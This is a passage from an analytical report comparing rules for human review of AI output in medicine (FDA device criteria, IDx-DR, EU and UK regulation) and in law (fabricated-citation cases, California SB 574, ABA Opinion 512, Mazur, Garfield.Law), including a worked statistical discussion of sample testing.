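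OsteoDetect is software that marks possible wrist fractures on X-rays. Before the FDA authorised it in 2018, 24 clinicians each read 200 cases in a study, with and without the software. With it, they found 80.3% of the fractures instead of 74.7%, but still missed about a fifth. They also correctly cleared 91.4% of the wrists without a fracture, up from 88.9%.

These figures measure how the clinician and the software perform together. They don't show how often a clinician changed a right answer because the software was wrong, since an average can improve while some readings get worse. Study participants also know that researchers will score their answers, and they have no other patients waiting.

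Software that only moves urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list doesn't need a reader study, because a radiologist still reads every scan. The maker may instead test the accuracy of the software alone and how quickly it sends an alert.

Human factors testing looks for mistakes people make when using a device. Under FDA guidance from 2016, the maker identifies critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if the user gets them wrong. It then watches representative users, generally at least 15 from each user group, perform these tasks in realistic conditions. For an image-marking tool, one critical task would be to examine the unmarked parts of the image. If several participants assume that no mark means no disease, the maker may have to redesign the display, because a warning in the manual might not change their behaviour.

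In 2021 the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's MHRA published ten non-binding principles of good machine learning practice. Under one of them, developers should focus on the performance of the human–AI team when a person is in the loop, and consider whether that person can interpret the output. This principle differs from the fourth criterion because a team can perform well even if the clinician does not know how the software reached its answer.

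### The European Union and the United Kingdom

EU law has no equivalent of the fourth criterion. Under the Medical Device Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction or treatment, however well it explains its recommendations. In the United States, drug-interaction alerts can fall outside the device rules, but in *Snitem* (2017) the EU Court of Justice held that software that uses a patient's data to detect interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. The court was interpreting the older EU directive, but the current regulation is at least as broad.

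The EU regulates the software more strictly when a wrong decision could cause more harm. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or lead to surgery, and in class III if it could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. An outside organisation called a notified body has to assess the device in all three classes.

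A maker in the EU must also reduce the risk of user error as far as possible, taking into account users' training and where they work. From August 2028, devices that need a notified body will also be subject to the human oversight duties in Article 14 of the AI Act. The chemotherapy tool would therefore face an outside assessment in the EU, even though its American maker could avoid one in the United States by disclosing the studies behind its ranking.

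The UK is between the two. Its device regulations derive from older EU directives, which put much software in the lowest class, where makers can certify their own products. But under the MHRA's software guidance, the professional's role can affect whether software counts as a device. Software may not be a device if it only provides information and the professional ultimately relies on their own knowledge, but it may be one if it performs a calculation or interprets data and the professional does not review the raw data.

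The British wording refers to what the professional reviews, while the American criterion refers to what the software enables them to review. A kidney specialist, for example, may have full access to the laboratory results behind a recommended dose but use the software to avoid going through them. This wouldn't count against the software in the United States, but in the UK it could be a reason to treat the software as a device.

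### Results that no clinician reads

Some regulated devices give a result without any clinician interpreting the image. The FDA authorised its first such device, IDx-DR, in April 2018. It checks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph both eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another screening in 12 months. If the photographs aren't good enough, it gives no result.

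IDx-DR could never have met the four criteria, because it analyses an image and gives a specific result, and its users generally lack the training to review the basis of that result. But failing the criteria only made it a device, and the FDA may authorise a device whose results nobody reviews if the evidence of its performance is good enough. American law therefore allows software onto the market without FDA review if clinicians can check it, but doesn't require human review of every medical AI output.

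Abràmoff and colleagues reported the evidence in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (2018). They enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites. The camera operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients, and expert graders at an independent reading centre decided who had more than mild disease.

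The researchers could fully analyse 819 patients. The software identified 173 of the 198 with more than mild disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 without it (89.5%). The published paper gives slightly different rates, 87.2% and 90.7%, which exceeded the researchers' preset targets of 85% and 82.5%.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have more than mild disease. At the trial's rates, the software would refer about 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 94 people who didn't need a referral. An eye specialist would examine everyone referred and discover the unnecessary referrals. No specialist would see the 13 missed patients, so their disease may go undetected until the next screening a year later.

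A clinic could ask its family doctor to approve each negative result, but a doctor who can't recognise early retinopathy in a photograph couldn't check the result. Such a review would fail the test of competence in data protection law and would probably find few of the 13 missed cases. Sending every photograph to a specialist would find more of them, but would lose much of the benefit of an immediate result. The FDA noted in 2018 that about half of Americans with diabetes did not see an eye doctor every year. Software that finds 87% of cases is a great improvement for a patient who would otherwise have no examination, but it could be worse than an examination by a good specialist.

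Clinic staff still have important work to do when using the device. They must exclude patients for whom it isn't authorised, such as those who already have persistent vision loss or have had laser treatment on the eye. They must also take usable photographs and make sure referred patients see a specialist. The FDA's rules for this type of device therefore require clinical performance data, a training programme, and human factors testing of how well the training works.

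The FDA has also cleared two competitors to IDx-DR, which is now called LumineticsCore. EyeArt, cleared in 2020, and AEYE-DS, cleared in 2022, detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist's interpretation. American doctors have had a billing code for autonomous retinal analysis since 2021. Oxipit's ChestLink, certified in Europe in 2022, reports on chest X-rays only when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. A missed tumour would be especially hard to notice in such a system, because no radiologist would read the X-ray unless the hospital also checked a sample of the normal reports.

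MedTech Dive reported in autumn 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. That August, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not guidance and proposes no change in policy. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper assesses risk by what the software does and by the consequences of relying on an incorrect output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) says the software's function can range from providing information that directs no action to acting fully autonomously. In the paper, the FDA also asks whether AI agents need extra evaluation because they offer fewer opportunities for human review, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for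 Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* reports that the FDA is considering whether to evaluate these devices by their competence, an approach partly inspired by how the medical profession examines and credentials clinicians. This would suit software whose answers are too varied for a single accuracy figure. But doctors are trustworthy partly because they answer for their mistakes and can lose their licences, as well as having passed exams. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and AI is among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

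Groups that represent health care providers want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI devices because, they argue, developers are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). The company behind IDx-DR accepted a similar principle years ago and took out malpractice insurance for its software's diagnoses. The providers' argument is strongest for devices like IDx-DR, whose users cannot check the result, and weaker where a doctor has the inputs, the studies and enough time to disagree with the software.

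## Legal practice: verification, supervision and judgement that cannot be delegated

Medical software can keep its exemption from the American device rules even if no doctor ever opens its explanation, but a court can fine a lawyer who files an AI-written brief without confirming that its citations are real. Lawyers who use AI also have duties beyond checking its output.

Suppose a lawyer uses a language model to draft a brief for a tenant facing eviction. The duty of verification requires the lawyer to check that the cases in the brief exist and support the tenant's argument. The duty to exercise professional judgement requires the lawyer to decide whether to make that argument or whether the tenant would do better to negotiate for two more months. If a junior colleague prepares the brief, a senior lawyer also has a duty to supervise how the colleague works. The lawyer might verify every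 case in the brief and still fail in judgement, for example by never asking whether the landlord's notice was valid.

### The ABA's "appropriate degree" of verification

Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, a lawyer may breach the duty of competence by relying on AI output without "an appropriate degree of independent verification". The ABA also expects lawyers to understand a tool's benefits and risks reasonably well or to draw on the expertise of someone who does (Holland & Knight, 2025).

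How much verification is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. The ABA accepts that a lawyer may need to verify less if the tool is designed for legal practice or performs a discrete task such as generating ideas, particularly where the lawyer's experience with the tool gives a reasonable basis for relying on it.

*American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (National Law Review, 2026) calls this advice wrong because suppliers change their tools constantly, so a lawyer's experience last week may not predict how a tool performs today. The ABA itself describes the technology as "a rapidly moving target". Its opinion also cites a Stanford study in which AI tools that leading legal research companies designed for legal practice hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. Mississippi's bar has nevertheless copied the ABA's sentence word for word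 and told its lawyers to "trust but verify".

The critic fears that lawyers who follow this advice will file fake citations. But elsewhere in the opinion, the ABA says lawyers must review AI output, including citations, and correct its errors before submitting anything to a court. The looser advice therefore matters most for work that no judge will see, such as a memo telling a client that a clause in an employment contract is unenforceable. An invented case could do just as much harm in such a memo, and no opposing lawyer would be checking for it.

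Checking less makes sense when a lawyer uses AI to generate ideas. A lawyer who asks for ten possible defences and discards eight has no reason to verify those eight. For legal research, though, the critic is right that experience with a tool is a weak basis for checking less. A lawyer who has never noticed a false answer may not have checked any answers. Even a lawyer who has checked 20 answers and found no errors can conclude with 95% confidence only that the tool's error rate is below about 14%.

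### How often legal tools hallucinate

The 17% to 33% range applies to products from spring 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it stated something false or cited a source that did not support what it said. An answer that cited only real cases could therefore still count as a hallucination, and a lawyer who checked only that each case existed would have missed the error.

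Later tests gave better results, although they measured different things. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI published a study comparing three legal research tools and ChatGPT with a group of lawyers on about 200 questions. The AI tools scored around 80% for accuracy and the lawyers 71%. The largest legal publishers did not take part, so the results do not show how much the products in the Stanford study had improved.

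In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues (2025) had law students complete realistic assignments with and without AI. Students who used a legal tool that retrieved documents from a database produced about as many hallucinations as students without AI. Those who used a general reasoning model produced more.

All these tests predate the models that law firms use in late 2026, so none of them gives a current error rate. Even a lower rate would not remove the need to check citations in a filing. If a tool answered falsely 2% of the time, a lawyer who asked it 50 questions for one case would have a 64% chance of receiving at least one false answer.

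### What courts require of filings

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing in an American federal court already certifies that its legal arguments are warranted, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer researched a passenger's injury claim with ChatGPT, which generated several fake cases. The lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real and received the answer that it was. A colleague who was admitted to practise in that court then signed the papers without reading the cases. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they had stood by the cases after the court questioned them.

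In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a federal appeals court in New York said that Rule 11 requires lawyers, at a minimum, to read the authorities they rely on and so confirm that these exist and are valid. The court added that lawyers do not need a special rule on AI to know that their submissions must be accurate.

In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and other AI tools to look for errors, but had not read the result before filing it. The court wrote that the attorney responsible for a filing should have "personally read and verified" every citation in it. It refused to compensate the opposing lawyers, who had apparently not noticed the fabrications either.

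California has since put a similar requirement into a statute, SB 574, after what the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026) describes as "a steady stream of cases" involving careless reliance on AI. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) sets two levels of verification:

- For AI output in general, an attorney must take "reasonable steps" to verify its accuracy and correct errors in any material the attorney uses.
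- For a court filing, an attorney responsible for submitting it must have "personally verified" every citation.

Attorneys must also tell the court if they used generative AI for a document they submit. If a filing breaks the citation rule, the court can impose sanctions unless the lawyer withdraws or corrects it, normally within 21 days. A firm is jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless there are exceptional circumstances.

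Earlier versions of the bill, which CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, kept the court's phrase "personally read and verified". Legislators removed "read and" shortly before passage and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney", according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*.

The second change lets lawyers share the work. If two attorneys are responsible for a brief with 60 citations, each could apparently verify 30. A paralegal's check would not be enough by itself. The effect of removing "read" is less clear, because the statute doesn't define "verified". A lawyer can use a citation service to confirm that a case exists and that no later court has overruled it, but can hardly confirm that the case supports an argument without reading at least the relevant passage. *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use* (Carolino, 2026) reports that Holland & Knight's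 lawyers think reasonable verification may include all three checks. They also stress that the rule covers every citation, including those taken from an associate or an old brief.

The leading English decision is *Ayinde* (2025), in which the High Court heard two cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man seeking accommodation from a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. In the other, a claim for £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist. The client had done the research himself, partly with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would depend on the client for the accuracy of legal research.

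The English High Court held that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' collection of judgments, before using them in professional work, including advice to clients as well as court filings. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research. Penalties include public criticism, referral to a regulator and, in the worst cases, proceedings for contempt of court. Partners and managers must make sure that everyone who provides legal services understands these duties, as the law firm CMS emphasises in *Artificial intelligence in litigation practice post Ayinde and Mazur*.

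Some judges also want a separate certificate. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft a filing or that a human had checked any AI-generated text against printed law reports or a traditional database. The federal appeals court for the same region proposed a similar rule but decided against it in 2024. In England and Wales, the Civil Justice Council, which advises on court procedure, proposed in early 2026 not to require a general declaration for documents that a named lawyer takes responsibility for. It proposed requiring a declaration for some witness statements, out of concern that AI might change the witness's account.

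A certificate adds little to the lawyer's legal duty, because signing already imposes that duty. It may still help lawyers who don't know the risk. The lawyer in *Noland* said he did not know that generative AI fabricates citations, and having to name on a form who had checked them might have prompted him to check.

### Judgement and California's two duties of competence

A lawyer could meet all of these courts' requirements and still leave the important decisions to a machine. Under ABA Opinion 512, lawyers may not rely solely on an AI tool for tasks that call for professional judgement, such as giving clients legal advice or negotiating their claims.

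California's bar goes into more detail in the State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which its board approved in May. The guidance states that competence requires more than finding and removing fabricated results. The lawyer must keep control of strategic decisions and of "the ultimate exercise of professional judgment". It describes two related duties:

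1. Before using an AI system for legal services, the lawyer must reasonably understand its capabilities, data sources, limitations, and material risks and benefits.
2. The lawyer must then exercise independent judgement by reviewing, verifying and correcting its outputs, with the learning and skill that the particular matter requires.

The first duty resembles a bank's validation of a model, although the lawyer doesn't have to run any tests. The lawyer must also reassess the system periodically as updates change it, and when using it for new legal tasks. This partly answers the critic of Opinion 512, since a Californian lawyer who is familiar with last year's version must still learn about this year's. The second duty applies to "all outputs used in providing legal services", so a Californian lawyer, unlike a British audit firm, can't use good test results as a reason to leave some outputs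 unread.

Suppose a language model drafts a letter for a dismissed employee, offering to settle her claim for $40,000. Her lawyer checks the dates, the salary and the two cases cited, finds no errors and sends the letter. The lawyer has verified the letter carefully but hasn't considered whether $40,000 is a sensible figure. If the employer has just lost a similar case and wants to avoid publicity, the client might have obtained twice as much. To exercise judgement, the lawyer would have to estimate what the claim is worth and be able to explain the choice of amount.

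Conley (2025), an American law professor, places the first exercise of judgement even earlier, arguing that competence requires an informed decision that using a specific tool for a specific task is in the client's interest. Conley says competence also requires lawyers to resist "automation complacency", which is close to what regulators call automation bias.

The duty of judgement is much harder to enforce than the duty to verify. A judge can establish in minutes that a case does not exist. To show that a lawyer adopted a settlement figure without thinking, a disciplinary authority would need evidence of how the lawyer worked, because the finished letter might look the same either way. The distinction still helps conscientious lawyers, because a lawyer who stops after verifying the citations will miss mistakes like the one in the settlement letter.

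### Have California's conduct rules changed?

California's guidance is not a conduct rule, but in August 2025 the state's supreme court directed the State Bar to consider adding the guidance's principles to the rules. A State Bar committee proposed amendments to the comments on six rules, including those on competence, candour to courts and supervision. The comments help lawyers interpret the rules but are not an independent basis for discipline.

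The first draft would have required lawyers to check all AI output, as the title of LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) indicates. The committee revised it in June after a public consultation. According to the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new comment on competence would require lawyers to use professional judgement about all aspects of using AI, including inputs and outputs. It would specifically require them to verify legal authorities they cite to a court, a client or anyone else. A lawyer who asked AI to summarise 500 emails would have to judge how far to check the summary, but the comment wouldn't require them to check every line.

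The second consultation closed on 6 August 2026. California Courts' *Use AI?* (2026), an article published on 3 September, still described new rules as "on the horizon" in its title, so they remained proposals then.

SB 574 has overtaken them. From January, an attorney in California "shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence". The statute doesn't define where assistance ends and delegation begins. Carolino reports that lawyers at Holland & Knight expect AI may help with research, drafting and document review while attorneys remain responsible for the legal judgement behind the work. The statute is stricter with arbitrators, the private judges whom parties choose to settle a dispute. They may not delegate "any part" of their decision-making to generative AI.

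New York has no equivalent statute, but the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 31 October. The guidelines place verification under diligence and address competence in a separate guideline. The association is a voluntary body, so lawyers don't break a rule merely by departing from the guidelines.

### Mazur and the supervision of delegated work

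Lawyers have always delegated work to non-lawyers, and a recent English case clarifies which responsibilities they keep when they do. Under the Legal Services Act 2007, only authorised people may "carry on the conduct of litigation" in England and Wales. Anyone else who does so commits an offence, unless they did not know and could not reasonably have known that they were doing so.

In *Mazur*, an employee without this authorisation had handled a law firm's claim for unpaid fees. The High Court held in 2025 that such employees could support a solicitor conducting litigation but could not conduct it themselves, even under a solicitor's supervision. This put in doubt the work of many experienced staff who run cases.

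The Court of Appeal reversed this in March 2026. According to the court's summary of *CILEX and others v. Mazur and others* (2026), "conduct of litigation" refers to the tasks, such as issuing a claim, while "carry on" refers to directing and controlling those tasks and being responsible for them. If a paralegal issues a claim on a solicitor's behalf, the solicitor is therefore the one carrying on the litigation, and the paralegal commits no offence.

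Responsibility in name is not enough. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* notes that the solicitor must also exercise proper direction, management, supervision and control. The court described a range of supervision:

- In some circumstances, the solicitor must approve steps before the employee takes them.
- In routine work, regular meetings and a sample of the employee's work may be sufficient.

The court left the details to the regulators. In June 2026 the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) expanded its guidance on supervision from nine pages to 24, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*. In one example, a solicitor could comply by supervising legal executives and paralegals through structured workflows, regular meetings and quality checks. In another, the SRA would not regard supervision as effective because a solicitor with their own caseload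 reviews the work of ten paralegals only every few months. Solicitors should also record why they chose their supervision arrangements.

### Does Mazur apply to AI?

*Mazur* concerned human staff, and the Court of Appeal did not decide whether a solicitor may delegate litigation to software. Its passage on sampling therefore does not permit a solicitor to check only a sample of the court documents an AI system produces. *Ayinde*, which did concern AI, requires a lawyer to check legal research before using it.

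The SRA has extended the supervision guidance to AI only to a limited degree. According to Legal Futures, firms may use AI tools to support supervision, but an authorised individual must remain accountable for the process and the work produced. For example, a firm could use AI to identify files with approaching deadlines. In that case the AI helps the solicitor supervise, rather than being treated as a junior employee whose work the solicitor supervises.

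Other guidance is closer to that second idea. In an older report on AI risks, the SRA told firms to "supervise AI systems, and staff use of them", according to Legal Futures' *SRA*. Holland & Knight describe American guidance that treats generative AI as the "nonlawyer" in the rule on supervising nonlawyers. California's guidance instead derives the duty to supervise technological agents from the lawyer's own competence.

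The comparison with a junior employee has limits, as it does for audit trainees. A paralegal may ask for help before doing something unusual. If a solicitor samples a paralegal's files, good results are evidence of the person's care and training, which probably carry over to the other files. Good results from an AI system are weaker evidence about an unusual file, because the system may fail on a type of document that no one has tested.

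In August 2026, after 42 reports of possible AI misuse in a year, the SRA published a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026). The notice creates no new rules, but the SRA will take it into account when exercising its powers. Solicitors Journal's *SRA cautions on AI use in law* (2026) quotes the regulator's position that individuals remain responsible for their work and advice whether or not they use AI.

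Akber Datoo, writing in the Law Gazette about *Mazur* and AI misuse, sees a danger in this emphasis on responsibility. Datoo compares the lawyer to a fuse, which is there to absorb the failure, not to direct the current. A solicitor who answers for thousands of AI-generated documents without time to read them would be in that position. The Court of Appeal's reasoning about human staff supports this concern by analogy, because under that reasoning responsibility without direction and control would be inadequate supervision.

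### Garfield.Law: can a client's approval replace professional review?

The SRA authorised Garfield.Law in 2025 as the first law firm in England and Wales to provide its services purely through AI. It helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000, from the first letter to the customer through to a small claims trial. The SRA lists the safeguards it examined before giving approval:

- the system takes a step only if the client has approved it;
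- it cannot propose relevant case law;
- the firm has processes for checking quality, protecting confidential information and avoiding conflicts of interest;
- supervision is closer in the initial launch phase;
- named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards, and so for all of the system's outputs.

The ban on case law removes the danger that courts dealt with in *Mata* and *Ayinde*, but many other details still need verification. Suppose a supplier uses Garfield to claim £4,500 from a customer. The client and a solicitor would be likely to notice different mistakes:

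| Mistake in the claim | Would the client notice? | Would a solicitor notice? |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has already paid £1,000 | Yes, from the client's own accounts | Only if the documents mention the payment |
| The claim describes the wrong goods | Yes | Perhaps, by comparing it with the invoice |
| Interest runs from the wrong date | Perhaps | Yes, by checking the payment terms |
| The claim is against the customer's director instead of the company | Perhaps not | Yes |
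| The contract requires the parties to try mediation first | Probably not | Yes, by reading the contract |

The client's approval is therefore useful for checking the facts, and it gives the firm authority to act. It is not professional review, because the client usually lacks the legal competence to find the last three mistakes and hires the firm for that competence. The High Court's criticism in *Ayinde* of a solicitor who relied on the client's research suggests that a firm can't defend an error of law by saying that the client approved it.

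In a television experiment reported in Legal Futures' *Pioneering AI law firm untroubled by impact of Mazur*, Channel 4 had Garfield and a trainee solicitor each prepare a claim for a builder owed £4,500. The trainee took four hours and cost £1,080 including tax, while Garfield took less than ten minutes and charged £120. The trainee's supervisor, who did not know who had written which documents, preferred the trainee's because they contained more information, and thought a judge would have to ask "quite a few questions" about Garfield's. The builder said he would choose the AI because of the price. The experiment covered only one claim and one assessor, but a professional noticed gaps in documents that a client might well have approved.

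Garfield's founder, the solicitor Philip Young, said that a qualified solicitor also checks each document before it goes out. The SRA's *Register of licensed bodies (ABS)* lists Young as the firm's head of legal practice, and he told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all outputs for the time being. As long as this continues, Garfield's supervision is stricter than the sampling that *Mazur* permits for routine work by staff.

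Judgement is a harder test for the firm. Garfield doesn't advise on the merits of a case, according to Global Legal Post's *Legal regulator approves first AI-driven law firm*. This avoids leaving that advice to a machine, but a client with a weak claim may approve every step without learning that they are likely to lose. Someone must also decide what to include in the claim and how to respond if the customer files a defence. A solicitor's judgement matters most in defended claims, which Young said make up only about 2–5% of cases but take the most time to check.

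Young also argued, before the appeal in *Mazur*, that the Garfield software is not a "person" under the Legal Services Act and so cannot conduct litigation. The argument may well be right about the offence, which only a person can commit, but it doesn't settle how closely the solicitor must supervise the system, because the firm is licensed to conduct litigation and remains subject to the SRA's standards.

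Young estimates that 70–80% of disputes end after the letter that precedes a claim. Lawyers on both sides in *Mazur* largely agreed that work before a claim begins is unlikely to count as conducting litigation, and the Court of Appeal recorded this without hearing full argument on the point. The SRA's general standards still cover these letters because a regulated firm sends them.

The firm's current arrangement will become expensive if the business succeeds. At five minutes a document, one solicitor would need more than eight hours to check 100 documents. Young has said he would recruit more solicitors and that the firm would build automated checks for letters in addition to human oversight.

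Checking only a sample of the letters would be cheaper but, as with a bank's loan refusals, would leave most individual errors uncorrected. Clients know what their customers owe, so they might catch some of these errors, but they would be much less likely to notice a mistake about the law. Garfield therefore has more reason to keep a solicitor reading the court documents than the routine letters.

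## How far the definitions agree: one task under each set of rules

A solicitor who checked only a sample of Garfield's letters would be doing something that some regulators accept and others do not. The differences are easiest to see if every profession has the same amount of work. Suppose an AI system processes 1,000 items overnight:

- for an auditor, it picks out which of a company's 1,000 sales contracts have a higher risk of misstated revenue;
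- for a lawyer, it summarises the 1,000 contracts of a company that a client wants to buy;
- for a bank, it scores 1,000 loan applications and refuses some of them;
- for a clinician, it reads 1,000 patients' records and recommends a follow-up for each patient.

A clinician's duties depend partly on where they practise. The FDA's test applies to the software and doesn't require a clinician to read anything. But Texas's SB 1188 allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis only if they review all records created with it, in line with the state medical board's standards. They must also tell patients that they use AI. The law took effect on 1 September 2025, according to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*.

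| Rules | What a person examines | When | Competence and power | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK audit: the FRC's contract example | Whether the selection fits what the auditor knows of the company, any question the tool refers to them, and then the selected contracts | During the tool's run and after it, with tests of the tool before release | Able to recognise deficiencies and decide the questions referred | Why the tool suited this audit, the contracts selected, their risk indicators and the tests performed |
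| US legal practice: ABA Opinion 512's contract example | A subset of contracts, compared with their summaries | Before relying on the other summaries | A lawyer who reasonably understands the tool | The example mentions none |
| US banking: Federal Reserve guidance | The scoring model | Generally before first use, with monitoring afterwards | Expertise, independence and the standing to have the model changed | The model's design and testing, but nothing for each application |
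| UK data protection: the ICO's draft | Every decision that is to count as having human involvement, with the data behind it | Before the decision takes effect | Training, and authority to alter the outcome | What the reviewer did |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, for the loans | No set number of outputs | While the system is in use | Competence, training, authority, and the means to override or stop the system | Automatic logs |
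| US medical software: the FDA's fourth criterion | Nothing compulsory, but the clinician must be able to check the basis of each recommendation | Before acting on it | A health care professional | None by the clinician |
| Texas law on AI in diagnosis | Every record created with AI | As the medical board's standards require | A practitioner acting within their licence | Medical records that meet the board's standards |

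The number of results that a person has to read therefore ranges from none to all 1,000. Falling short of the two highest figures has different consequences. A doctor in Texas who skips some of the records breaks a condition for using AI at all, whereas a UK bank that leaves refusals unread may generally continue, provided that it treats them as solely automated and gives applicants the safeguards.

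Even a rule that covers every record can leave gaps. If a Texas doctor's software wrote notes only for the 40 patients it flagged for follow-up, the doctor could arguably comply by reviewing those 40 notes. The doctor would never see the patients the software had wrongly left out.

The American guidance on models wouldn't cover a language model that the bank used to read the applications. In April 2026 the OCC announced that the agencies planned to request information on how banks use AI, including generative AI.

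### The auditor's contracts and the lawyer's contracts

The two examples in the table involving contracts are very similar. In both, someone tests the tool, and after that nobody has to check each result.

In the FRC's hypothetical example, auditors would traditionally have tested a sample of the contracts, and the AI tool chooses a better-targeted sample. The tool divides every contract into numbered segments, and a language model extracts terms that may indicate risk. Some indicators are unambiguous, such as a refund clause or a contract longer than a certain limit. Others need evaluation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, and the model evaluates each of these with a separate prompt. Ordinary software combines the results into a risk score, and every contract above a threshold goes into the sample.

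Since the auditor doesn't check each classification, the firm's confidence comes from other sources:

- **Testing.** Before release, specialists test each prompt and then the whole tool on contracts from different sectors. They include some deliberately ambiguous contracts to find out whether the tool asks for help.
- **Escalation.** The tool refers a question to the auditor if it is unsure what to extract or how to evaluate it. This depends on the tool recognising its own uncertainty.
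- **Later audit work.** The auditor tests the selected contracts, partly according to the risks the tool found in them, and watches for signs that it has sorted the contracts badly.

The FRC reasons that, because nobody reviews the classifications one by one, the tool's performance in testing is "a good proxy" for its performance in real audits. If auditors corrected its classifications, the tests would measure only part of the process.

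The later audit work is better at finding contracts that the tool selected unnecessarily than risky contracts that it missed, because nobody opens the unselected ones. If 100 of the 1,000 contracts are risky and the tool selects 90 of them, the auditor could test all 90 perfectly and still learn little about the other ten. The FRC tells auditors to stay alert for unexpected risk among the unselected contracts, and a firm can lower the threshold so that the tool selects more contracts. A team could also read a random sample of a few dozen unselected contracts, although the example doesn't include this step.

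Under ABA Opinion 512, a lawyer who uses AI to "review and summarize numerous, lengthy contracts" may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller subset and found those summaries accurate.

The main difference is whether later work could catch the tool's mistakes. The auditor's tool selects which contracts a person will read closely, and the audit team may do other work on revenue that could reveal what the tool missed. The lawyer's summaries may be the last thing anyone reads before the client buys the company. If a summary leaves out a clause that lets the company's largest customer cancel after a sale, the client may learn of the clause only when that customer leaves.

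The ABA's example doesn't address this difference. The critic in the National Law Review objects that the example leaves out the importance of the contracts, the consequences of missing a provision and whether the subset is representative. The supplier might also change the model or a setting between the test and the real work. The critic would accept subset testing as support for a limited first pass, but would want a recent test of the same tool and documents before anyone relies on the summaries.

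This criticism is right for the purchase of a company, but it matters less if the lawyer only wants to sort the contracts by renewal date and will read each one before it expires. The FRC's guidance handles changes to the tool better, because it suggests that firms control updates and consider certifying a tool again when an update materially alters its performance. An audit firm has a central team to do this, but a lawyer in a small practice may not know that the tool has been updated.

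### What 60 accurate summaries prove

Neither the FRC nor the ABA says how many items to test. Suppose the lawyer draws 60 of the 1,000 contracts at random, compares each with its summary and finds no errors.

If 5% of all the summaries were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). At 95% confidence, an error-free sample of 60 is consistent with an error rate of up to about 4.9%, the value of *p* that solves (1 − *p*)^60 = 0.05, so about 50 of the 1,000 summaries could be faulty. A more exact calculation, which accounts for the sample being 6% of the whole set, gives 47.

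This is an upper limit, and the true number may well be zero. But the test doesn't justify telling the client that the summaries are accurate. To be equally confident that fewer than ten were wrong, the lawyer would have to read about 260 contracts and find no errors. At an hour per contract, that would still take 740 fewer hours than reading them all.

If even one of the 60 summaries is wrong, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 7.7%, or 77 summaries. The ABA's example covers only a test in which the summaries prove accurate, so the lawyer has to decide whether to test more, fix the tool or read everything.

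The calculation assumes that the lawyer chose the 60 contracts at random from the set. If the lawyer takes the first 60 in the folder, and these are all recent contracts on a standard form, the test shows very little about older contracts that the company negotiated individually.

It also assumes that the lawyer notices every error in the sample. A lawyer who notices only 70% of them could find nothing wrong in 60 summaries even if the true error rate were about 7%.

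A random sample can also miss errors concentrated in one type of contract. If the set includes 20 contracts with handwritten amendments and the tool misreads all of them, there is a 29% chance that none will be in the sample. Any particular contract, such as the one with the largest customer, has only a 6% chance of being sampled. A sensible lawyer would read the most valuable and most unusual contracts in full and sample only the rest.

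Audit firms test a tool on other companies' contracts before releasing it, so even 300 perfect results would be weak evidence about a client whose contracts are unlike those in the test. Auditors in the FRC's example must therefore confirm that the company, its revenue and its contracts meet set criteria before they use the tool.

### The same words for different duties

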